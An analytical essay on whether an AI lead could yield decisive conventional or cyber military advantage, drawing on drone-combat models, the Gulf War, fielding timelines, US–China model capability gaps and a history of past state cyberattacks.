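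## Could AI-designed conventional weapons leave a rival's forces helpless?

A large AI lead might matter a great deal in a war that both sides kept non-nuclear, such as one over an island or a border province. But a state can win such a war without leaving its rival's forces unable to fight back, and arguments about AI often confuse these two outcomes. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes them in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He expects AGI to give its owner real advantages in battle, but smaller ones than people imagine, because modern armies already have to survive against opponents who shoot accurately and learn quickly.

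People who expect AI to give a state a decisive military advantage usually have in mind drone swarms, surveillance that leaves nowhere to hide, command at machine speed, or a weapon nobody has thought of yet. The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published on 22 January 2026, is relevant to the first three. Zachary Burdette and six colleagues broke warfare down into four contests that recur in almost any war, and asked how each would change if armed forces no longer ran short of human brainpower. The contests are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attackers against defenders of computer networks.

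The team based their preliminary assessment on simple combat models, military history and results in computer science. They did not measure how any AI system performs in combat, so their findings are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

### Drone swarms

Drones in a swarm share information and divide tasks among themselves, so one operator can direct hundreds of them. A hundred drones may overwhelm an air defence battery that can track and shoot at only ten targets at once.

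Analysts usually estimate how much numbers matter with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. Suppose every aircraft on each side can fire at any aircraft on the other. A larger force then does more damage per minute and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that combat power therefore rises with the square of a force's size but only in proportion to the lethality of each member. If one side has *A* aircraft of lethality *a* and the other has *B* aircraft of lethality *b*, the side with the larger of *aA²* and *bB²* wins.

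ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the RAND study, illustrates this with 300 fighters against 950 cheap drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

The nine-to-one ratio is the RAND team's rough estimate of the advantage that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. They estimate that three times as many Mustangs could still have beaten it. They suspect that nine to one is about the largest advantage any side can hope for against a sophisticated opponent. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that price, the 950 drones would cost about as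 much as 200 J-20s, so the winning side would also have spent less.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone can shoot at everyone. If the fighters have longer-range missiles and can pick off a few drones at a time, a side's strength no longer grows with the square of its numbers. The fighters then win easily, with 9 × 300, or 2,700, against the drones' 950. Better sensors and longer range could protect the drones, but would also make them more expensive. ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins "every time" is therefore too strong. According to the study's key findings, which Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* reprints, cheap systems have a growing cost advantage for some purposes, but expensive ones are expected to keep important roles.

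If a force's strength rises in proportion to the quality of its drones but with the square of their number, a rival whose drones are half as good needs only 41 per cent more of them to draw level. A country with more factories could therefore make up for considerably worse software. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that helps a drone hit its target can have more strategic impact than a far more powerful general-purpose one. Hendrycks and colleagues list next-generation drones among their possible superweapons, and their first recommendation for military strength is a reliable drone supply chain.

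Large coordinated swarms were still mostly a prospect in 2026. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk, Scharre reported after visiting Ukraine that both sides used drones heavily but that people still piloted most of them remotely. Autonomy has spread since then, but *The Autonomous Battlefield*, a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, still describes platoon- or battalion-sized groups of machines that coordinate without human help as a future development. Militaries would have to make hundreds of drones cooperate while an enemy jams their communications, and replace the losses fast enough to do it again the next day.

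### How quickly Russia and Ukraine adapted

Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones. The drones have made it very dangerous to move near the front, but they have not left either army helpless.

Each improvement has produced a response. When small drones became a serious threat, both armies jammed the radio link between drone and pilot. Drone makers then replaced the radio with a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, or added software that could steer the drone through its last few hundred metres. Troops hung nets over roads and trenches, and these nets work against any small drone, whatever its software. Weisiger argues more broadly that a system giving one side a large advantage becomes the other side's most important target, so its owner has to keep replacing it.

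Precision weapons that relied on a single signal fared badly in Ukraine because Russia could jam the signal without building comparable weapons. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that Russian jamming had cut the hit rate of Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, to below 10 per cent within months, and that Ukraine had stopped using it.

Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing soldiers with machines. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) describes a Ukrainian assault at Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, that used only robots. People still steered the robots remotely, and infantry are needed to hold ground after an attack. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that Western countries put too much faith in unmanned systems and too little in large numbers of soldiers, partly because of cultural bias.

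The war in Ukraine is an imperfect guide to one in which one side has a large AI lead, because the two armies have had similar technology and copied each other's ideas. A state that could redesign its drones every day might stay ahead of an opponent that needed a month to respond. But it would still have to manufacture each new design and deliver it to its troops, and some of the opponent's countermeasures, such as nets, take very little time or skill.

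A nuclear-armed opponent could also try to stop a swarm with a specially designed nuclear weapon whose electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* considers this possibility and, after a workshop and scenario exercises, concludes that military AI does not by itself make anyone more likely to use such weapons, and that damage and casualties matter more. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary military AI, but a swarm that was destroying a country's whole army would cause that kind of damage.

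### Seeing everything on the battlefield

AI can search satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts, and pass what it finds to the nearest weapon. Christian Brose of Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons, has written that hiding may become impossible in a world that is "becoming one giant sensor". Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) contrasts this prediction with the use of generative AI for deception, including faked text and voice messages.

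Finding rare targets is harder than a system's accuracy might suggest. If an army has 100 missile launchers among 100,000 vehicles, software that classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly will find 99 of the launchers but also flag 999 ordinary vehicles, so only about one alert in eleven will be real. If AI raises the accuracy to 99.9 per cent, half of the alerts will be real, and an attacker with plenty of cheap weapons could hit everything on the list. The defender can respond by adding decoys that look much more like launchers than ordinary lorries do.

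Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help with this kind of deception as well. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead and occasionally reveal a real unit to make the picture more confusing. The Allies used phantom armies to deceive Germany before D-Day, but commanders have often relied on a few talented amateurs for such tricks. Software could carry them out continuously. They conclude that militaries will get better at finding enemy forces, but that the side trying to hide can remain competitive if it invests in deception.

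The study's case includes a theoretical argument about the limits of sensor fusion by Geist, one of its authors, but the practical case for deception does not depend on that theory. An earlier article in War on the Rocks suggests arranging decoys, fake signals and real equipment so that together they make no sense to people or machines. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, so an army could confuse it by adding signs of fakery to real radio traffic. A RAND report on attempts to fool image-recognition software found that specially designed patterns are difficult to use in the field and that cheaper forms of concealment often work better. It also found that combining several kinds of sensor makes the software harder to fool, so a defender has to disguise a vehicle's heat and radar echo as well as its appearance.

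The United States already has a working AI-assisted targeting system called Maven. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published in September 2026, Ved Shinde writes that American forces are using it in the Persian Gulf and that it speeds up targeting decisions tenfold "without sacrificing analytical judgement". He gives no measurements to support either the speedup or the preserved judgement. Even if both are true, they are weak evidence about what AI achieved in the 2026 fighting with Iran, because they don't show how many of the targets were real, how many the strikes destroyed or how soon Iran's forces changed their habits.

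Surveillance could leave an army helpless only if it kept working across a whole theatre of war while the enemy shot at the sensors, jammed them and filled the area with decoys. Neither side in Ukraine has come close to achieving such surveillance.

### Faster command

A commander who decides faster can strike a target before it moves and force the enemy to react to a situation that has already changed. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* claims that AI now combines intelligence, assesses threats and recommends actions, which shortens decision-making from days to minutes. It calls for the Pentagon to replace its large headquarters staffs, a model about 200 years old, with smaller ones that rely on AI.

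Faster decisions speed up only part of an operation. Suppose an army takes an hour to hit a target it has detected, and spends 20 minutes of that hour deciding what to do. If AI makes the decision ten times faster, the strike still takes 42 minutes, because aircraft and shells travel no faster. The benefit is much greater when deciding causes most of the delay, as in planning a large air campaign, or when weapons are already close to their targets.

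Burdette and colleagues think *mission command*, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, will remain the best arrangement. They do not expect AI to centralise command in one machine that directs every unit, or to scatter it among machines that decide for themselves. Units at the front know things that headquarters does not, and vice versa. AI can help both make better decisions, but it cannot use information that has not reached it.

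The war in Ukraine suggests that centralized command is easy to attack. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called the country "the graveyard of command posts", because large headquarters are easy to find and hit. A central AI that needs a constant flow of data from the front would also be vulnerable, since an enemy could jam the links or bomb the computers.

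Moving decisions to the machines at the front avoids that problem but reduces human control. *The Autonomous Battlefield* predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour using AI in command, warn that approval could shrink to an officer clicking "accept, accept, accept". Losing control is a military problem as well as a moral one. The American defence research centre CNAS (2026) notes that general-purpose AI models fail in unfamiliar ways and can be hacked and manipulated. An enemy that found such a weakness could exploit it across an entire force at once, whereas human officers tend to make different mistakes from one another.

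Good judgement also has limits, even when it is fast. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940, when the Germans tricked the Allies into sending their best forces to the Low Countries and then attacked through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. A superhuman planner might have recognised the German plan as the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. No existing command system can reliably beat a deliberately unpredictable opponent, and making decisions faster would not change that.

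### What the 1991 Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War is the best historical argument for a decisive conventional advantage, because the coalition left much of Iraq's army helpless. He notes in Situational Awareness that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally need three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender, but the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers.

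The losses were more lopsided than a simple advantage in equipment would predict. Suppose each side had started with 3,000 tanks and fought according to Lanchester's equations until Iraq had none left. For the coalition to lose only 31, each of its tanks would have had to be nearly 50 times as effective as an Iraqi one, far above the nine to one that Burdette and colleagues regard as a practical ceiling. But the armies did not fight like that, since aircraft destroyed many of Iraq's tanks and crews abandoned others.

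Technology explains much of the result. Stealth aircraft and anti-radar missiles broke up Iraq's air defences, which let the coalition bomb the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The coalition used satellite navigation to guide its armoured columns across open desert that Iraq had left lightly defended. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let American gunners see through smoke and blowing sand and hit tanks whose crews could not see them.

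But Iraqi mistakes made this technology far more effective. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle pointed out that US Marines with older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles also suffered very light losses. Iraqi units had often piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand did not stop American shells, and it showed gunners where to aim. Iraqi commanders failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so attacks surprised their crews. Biddle examined computer simulations of 73 Easting, a battle in which a small American force destroyed much of a Republican Guard brigade. When the simulated Iraqis avoided their worst mistakes, American losses rose sharply, although the Americans' equipment was unchanged.

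Biddle concluded that advanced weapons do severe damage to an unskilled enemy but much less to a skilled one. The coalition's own skill also mattered. In a framework used by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a military revolution requires new technology, new ways of fighting and new organisations. By 1991 the United States had spent more than a decade working on all three.

Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would also provide the skill, by planning better than any general and training troops better than any instructor. An attacker might then beat even a competent army as easily as Iraq's was beaten. But Iraq's worst mistakes were failures to follow routines that good armies already knew. To beat a well-trained army that easily, an attacker would need a method that defeats those routines even when soldiers carry them out properly.

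Another objection, from Fearon in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is that better targeting may favour the defender. An attacking army has to leave cover, move along a few usable routes and gather enough force to break through, which makes it easier to find, while a defender can stay dispersed and underground. Weisiger similarly expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to take as AI improves.

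The Gulf War does not refute this, because only the coalition could see what the other side's forces were doing. Its aircraft had destroyed or driven off anything that might have shown Iraq where the main attack was forming. In Ukraine, where both sides can watch each other's forces, large armoured attacks have mostly failed. An attacker with much better AI would therefore have to stop the defender from watching its forces before better targeting could produce a victory as one-sided as that of 1991. That is harder now that every platoon has its own drones than it was when surveillance meant a few radars and aircraft. The defender also does not need AGI, since small models can recognise a tank, and Weisiger thinks many of the benefits of machine speed will arrive well before AGI.

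A rival's AI lead is a much greater danger to a weak army than to a strong one. Weisiger expects the gap between forces that use AI well and those that don't to widen, as the United States' quick defeat of Iraq's army in 2003 suggests. A state with a large AI lead might well crush a badly trained opponent that has no nuclear weapons. To do the same to China, Russia or the United States, it would have to defeat forces that expect accurate fire and have prepared for it.

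### Biological weapons and undiscovered ones

AI might also help a state develop biological weapons, but a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own troops, its allies and eventually its own population. Vaccinating everyone beforehand would reduce the danger, but it would be hard to do in secret, and the vaccine might stop working if the disease changed as it spread. Disease also works slowly, so a nuclear-armed victim would have time to retaliate. The United States gave up its offensive biological programme in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for such weapons. They are more plausible as a threat from a desperate state, or from a group that does not care who dies, than as a way to defeat an army and survive.

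Weapons based on future discoveries are the hardest to assess because, as Weisiger observes, almost by definition nobody can predict what they would look like. AI could do decades of research in a few years and find a physical effect or a material that nobody expected. As of 2026, no government had publicly demonstrated a weapon based on a principle that an AI system had discovered.

Large armies are spread out, keep reserves and have several ways to move, communicate and shoot. An invention that defeats only one of these, such as a perfect jammer or an unstoppable missile, would leave the others working. To make an army helpless, a weapon would have to affect nearly everything at once, or destroy things so cheaply that having many of them no longer helped. The atomic bomb came close to doing this, which is the main reason not to dismiss the idea.

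Rivals might get less warning of an AI-designed weapon than countries had of the atomic bomb. Scientists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and physicists in several countries soon realised that it might lead to a weapon. A state whose AI made a comparable discovery could keep it inside a single laboratory, and its rivals might learn of it only when they noticed the factories making the weapon.

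## How quickly could an AI lead become a fielded weapon?

Before a discovery becomes a usable weapon, engineers have to design and test it, factories have to produce it, and the armed forces have to learn to use it. Meanwhile, rivals can catch up in AI or prepare a defence. A lead in AI gives a military advantage only if the leader has the weapon ready for use before rivals do either.

### What AI can speed up

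AI should shorten the design stage the most, because design is mainly thinking and calculation. A state with good enough models could work on every part of a missile at once and reject bad designs in simulation before building any hardware.

But designers often have to wait for a measurement. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos were working on a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, like a gun. When they tested plutonium from a working reactor, they found it gave off too many stray neutrons, so the bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. They had to switch to a different design. Theory had suggested the problem, but nobody could measure it until a reactor had made the plutonium.

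Testing is harder to speed up, even for vaccines. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that solving a computational problem can sometimes lead almost immediately to a real product, such as a new drug or vaccine. But in January 2020 Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of a covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, although governments were spending freely to avoid delays.

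Weapons don't need clinical trials, and AI could reduce the number of tests by choosing the most informative ones, but a new rocket would still need test flights. A weapon that contains AI also needs extra testing because, as Weisiger warns, a military AGI would probably have blind spots when first deployed, and an enemy would look for them.

Production depends on machine tools, materials and trained workers. AI can plan a factory and find faults on the assembly line, but people still have to build the factory. To adopt the weapon, the armed forces then have to work out tactics, train crews, stock spare parts and usually take money from another unit against its wishes.

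### Three years, fourteen years and three weeks

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, after research that began in 1939, and bombed Hiroshima three years later, in August 1945. More than 80 per cent of the project's cost went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. A perfect bomb design in 1942 would not have produced the uranium any sooner. But better scientific advice would have saved time, because the project built several kinds of uranium plant at once without knowing which would work.

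The F-35 fighter took much longer, even though the United States had decades of experience with jet fighters. Lockheed Martin won the development contract in October 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015, nearly 14 years later. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024.

At the other extreme, American engineers produced a new bunker-busting bomb, the GBU-28, in about three weeks during the 1991 Gulf War. They filled surplus artillery barrels with explosive and attached laser-guidance kits. The Air Force dropped two just before the war ended. An AI system that found a new use for existing parts might give its owner a weapon just as quickly, but only a handful would be available at first.

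The F-35 is more typical. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the costliest American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon has a faster route that is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with technologies that were not ready.

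AI might help with that problem by getting the technologies ready sooner. It would help less with weapons that soldiers do not want or cannot use. The US Army has spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on an augmented-reality headset for infantry and, according to GAO, still has no operational capability.

These American averages are a poor guide to how quickly a frightened government could field a weapon, because they cover very complicated weapons bought in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine have changed their drones much faster.

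### How long AI leads last

Researchers usually measure a lead in AI by how long ago the leading country released a model as good as its rival's newest one. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then chooses the values that best fit the results. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The tests in DeepSeek's own report implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some private, which makes it harder for developers to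 train models on the answers.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same approach to a newer Chinese model. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber skills, in an analysis quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a general capabilities index, which it uses to compare Chinese with American models and, separately, to measure the gap between closed and *open-weight* models. Developers publish the trained parameters of open-weight models, so any state with enough chips can run them. The gap between open and closed models therefore limits how far the leader can be ahead of a country with no AI developers of its own.

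| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against US models, overall and on cyber tasks | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | Two open-weight Chinese models against closed models on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
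| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models on a general index since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models on the same index since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

Other reports suggest that the gap has almost disappeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test.

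On an easy test, two models can get similar scores even if one is much more capable. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek solves 95 per cent of the tasks in an easy test, GPT-5.5 should solve about 99.6 per cent. On harder tasks that DeepSeek solves 20 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 78 per cent of the time. Designing a new weapon is presumably more like the harder tasks.

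A model can also be ahead in one skill and behind in another. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did in about 20.

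The gap between American and Chinese models may be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests that the gap could reach nine months, because the United States has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers are making it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers.

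All these figures cover models that companies have released or are about to release. A company or government that secretly had a much better model would have a longer lead than these figures show. The figures also measure past progress, so a Chinese model matching an American one from seven months ago does not prove that China will match today's best American model in another seven months.

### A simple model of the window

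In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be and getting no clear answer. For a weapon, the lead it needs depends on the gap between the two countries' models and on how long each country takes to build things.

Suppose the leader starts work on a weapon at month zero. The rival starts on a counter either when its own AI catches up, because it can then work out the threat for itself, or when it detects the leader's programme, whichever comes first. The leader's usable window is then:

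window = the earlier of catch-up and detection + time to build a counter − time to field the weapon

A positive answer is the number of months the leader has the weapon before the rival has a counter. If the answer is negative, the counter is ready first. The figures below, in months, are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

| Case | Catch-up | Detection | Counter | Fielding | Window |
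|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fielding | 12 | 24 | 36 | 60 | −12 |
| AI cuts fielding to a year | 12 | 24 | 36 | 12 | +36 |
| AI speeds up only the design | 12 | 24 | 36 | 42 | +6 |
| AI speeds up the counter as well | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | +12 |
| Early detection and a cheap counter | 12 | 6 | 3 | 12 | −3 |

In the first case, the 60 months might consist of 20 for design, 12 for testing, 16 for production and 12 for adoption. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, fielding still takes 42 months. To field the weapon in 12 months, the leader must also complete the other three stages in 10 months instead of 40.

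If the weapon and the counter take equally long to build, the leader's advantage lasts as long as the rival's delay in starting. With an AI lead of seven months, the leader would have the weapon to itself for at most seven months. To keep its advantage longer, it needs either a weapon that is much quicker to build than any counter, or a rival that builds slowly even after its AI has caught up.

The length of the window depends heavily on which counter the rival chooses. Suppose, again for illustration, that the leader needs three years to build a network for finding submarines and the rival needs six to build a new class of submarine. If the rival starts a year after the leader, the window lasts four years. But if the rival could protect its existing submarines with decoys and new patrol routes in six months, it would be ready before the leader finished the network.

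In the model, the rival starts to respond at the moment of detection, but a government may see a threat and do little about it. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project during the war, yet the Soviet Union began a full-scale programme only after Hiroshima. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the United States had a monopoly for four years. The start and end of the leader's advantage may also be hard to date, because the leader may have too few weapons at first to do anything decisive, and a counter may be only partly effective.

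### Could AI speed up the factories too?

Pimpale thinks military hardware could become ten times cheaper even without better robots, because so much of the cost is office work. His evidence is the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of the products and launches they sell.

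If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To make their products ten times cheaper, they would also have to cut the remaining costs by a factor of three to five. Pimpale gives some reasons to think they could. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers another company's research and testing, which AI could also make cheaper. Military products also involve more paperwork than commercial ones, and staff with security clearances are expensive. His argument makes a large fall in costs plausible, but it is weaker evidence that development would be faster, because a rocket engine that costs a tenth as much may still need as many months on a test stand.

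Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could also transform factories, first raising physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers more effectively. Robots would then replace the workers, and factories full of robots could build copies of themselves about once a year.

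Even such rapid growth might not make a short lead decisive. If industrial capacity doubles every year, a state with a seven-month head start has only about 50 per cent more capacity than an otherwise equal rival. If capacity doubles every month, the same head start gives the leader 128 times as much.

The two sides may also start with very different amounts of industry. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. If China also started with nine times the overall industrial capacity, and capacity doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of more than three years to match China. An industrial explosion would therefore favor the side with more factories unless the AI leader was far ahead or its factories multiplied much faster.

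An AI lead would most plausibly become a weapon quickly through automated research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. If this made progress ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on this kind of acceleration. Since software is easy to copy, an improvement could spread through all of the leader's systems within hours. That would make designing weapons very fast, but the leader would still need time to build and test them.

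### Why armed forces adopt new weapons slowly

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But for most of the next two decades the Royal Air Force, rather than the navy, controlled the aircraft on British carriers. By 1941 Japan and the United States were ahead in carrier warfare.

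Horowitz's argument can also work in the leader's favour. If a weapon is hard to adopt, the leader takes longer to field it, but a rival that wants to copy it faces the same difficulty. A state that has already reorganised its forces could keep its advantage for years, even after everybody understood the technology. How long it does so depends largely on whether the rival needs to copy the weapon or can counter it with something simpler, such as a net over a road.

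In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that change will be slow. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products with them, and both from the much slower spread of those products through society. Electricity is one of their examples. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had changed how their buildings were laid out and how people worked.

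Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument is not a forecast about weapons. An army at war has a much stronger reason to change quickly than a factory owner whose steam engine still works. But a state with an AI lead would have to prepare a surprise attack in peacetime, when its armed forces have many of the factory owner's reasons for delay.

Fearon expects the greatest military benefit of AGI to go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient. He thinks this depends more on governments and societies than on the quality of the AI. Even an ideal plan drawn up by an AI system would take contracts from some companies and jobs from some regions, and the people with the most useful information would often have reasons to hide it. A government can override some of this resistance in an emergency, as the United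 States did when it gave the Manhattan Project first claim on scarce materials.

AI could speed up the adoption of some weapons. An air force needs years to train a good fighter pilot, but it can copy a program that flies a drone onto ten thousand drones in a day. It would still have to build the drones, maintain them and decide who may order them to attack. A cyberweapon needs even less preparation, because a small team can use it from an office and the leading state can make unlimited copies at almost no cost. The seven-month lead that is too short to build a fleet of satellites might therefore be long enough to prepare a cyberattack, although the victim can also copy a software fix to all its machines very quickly.

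## How much damage can a cyberattack do to a state?

No cyberattack on record has come close to leaving a country helpless. Cyberweapons may be quick to deploy, but the attacks aimed at breaking machinery took years to prepare.

Most state hacking is theft. The intruder copies files and leaves the originals in place, so the victim's computers keep working and the victim may not notice for years. Stolen plans and passwords can still be very useful in a war.

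Other attacks disrupt computers, for example by erasing their disks. Most offices use the same few operating systems, so one program can do this to many victims. The losses can be large, but a company with good backups can wipe its machines, reinstall its software and be working again within days or weeks.

Damaging physical equipment is harder, because the attackers have to make a machine run in a way that breaks it. Every power station has its own layout, settings and safety devices, so the attackers need to learn how a particular plant works, usually without a chance to practise on it. Software also cannot override every safety device. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator using only computer commands, but they had switched off its protective equipment first. Real attackers would have to disable that equipment without anyone noticing.

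### What past attacks did

| Attack | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | About 5 years | Broke perhaps 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | 31 months, including the work on the 2015 attack | Cut about 200 megawatts of supply near Kyiv | 75 minutes |
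| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to many other countries | Days to weeks for many firms |
| Viasat, 2022 | Not public | Disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems | Weeks for customers who needed a new modem |
| Volt Typhoon, revealed in 2023 | Access to some networks for at least 5 years | No publicly reported disruption | None needed so far, apart from removing the intruders |

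Stuxnet is the clearest case of a cyberattack causing physical damage. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. The program made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably broke about a tenth of the machines there, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

Most of the preparation for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid went into learning to operate the control systems. Maschmeyer reconstructed the attack in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) from forensic reports and interviews in Ukraine. Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, sent its first deceptive emails to energy companies in May 2014. It needed about five months to find a way into the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them.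 When it cut the power on 23 December 2015, staff at the ageing plants switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The country lost about 0.015 per cent of a day's electricity.

NotPetya did far more economic damage, without breaking any machinery. In June 2017 Sandworm hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and it then spread by itself. It looked like *ransomware*, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays, but nobody could unscramble the files. Maschmeyer reports that it reduced Ukraine's GDP for the year by about 0.5 per cent. The White House later put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

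The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, came closest to a military purpose. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled modems that connected customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to one of the company's satellites. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Thousands of German wind turbines lost remote monitoring but kept turning. How much the attack hurt Ukraine's army is disputed. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite as a backup.

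Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that it and the US government link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies any involvement. Breaking a utility's pumps takes much more than access to its office computers, and outsiders do not know how many of the victims the group could have seriously harmed.

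In January 2026 much of Caracas lost power as American forces arrived to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the blackout to American expertise, and America's most senior general listed Cyber Command among the organisations that had helped. American aircraft were bombing targets in the area at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the blackout hackers caused. Even if they caused all of it, they did so to support a raid by soldiers and aircraft.

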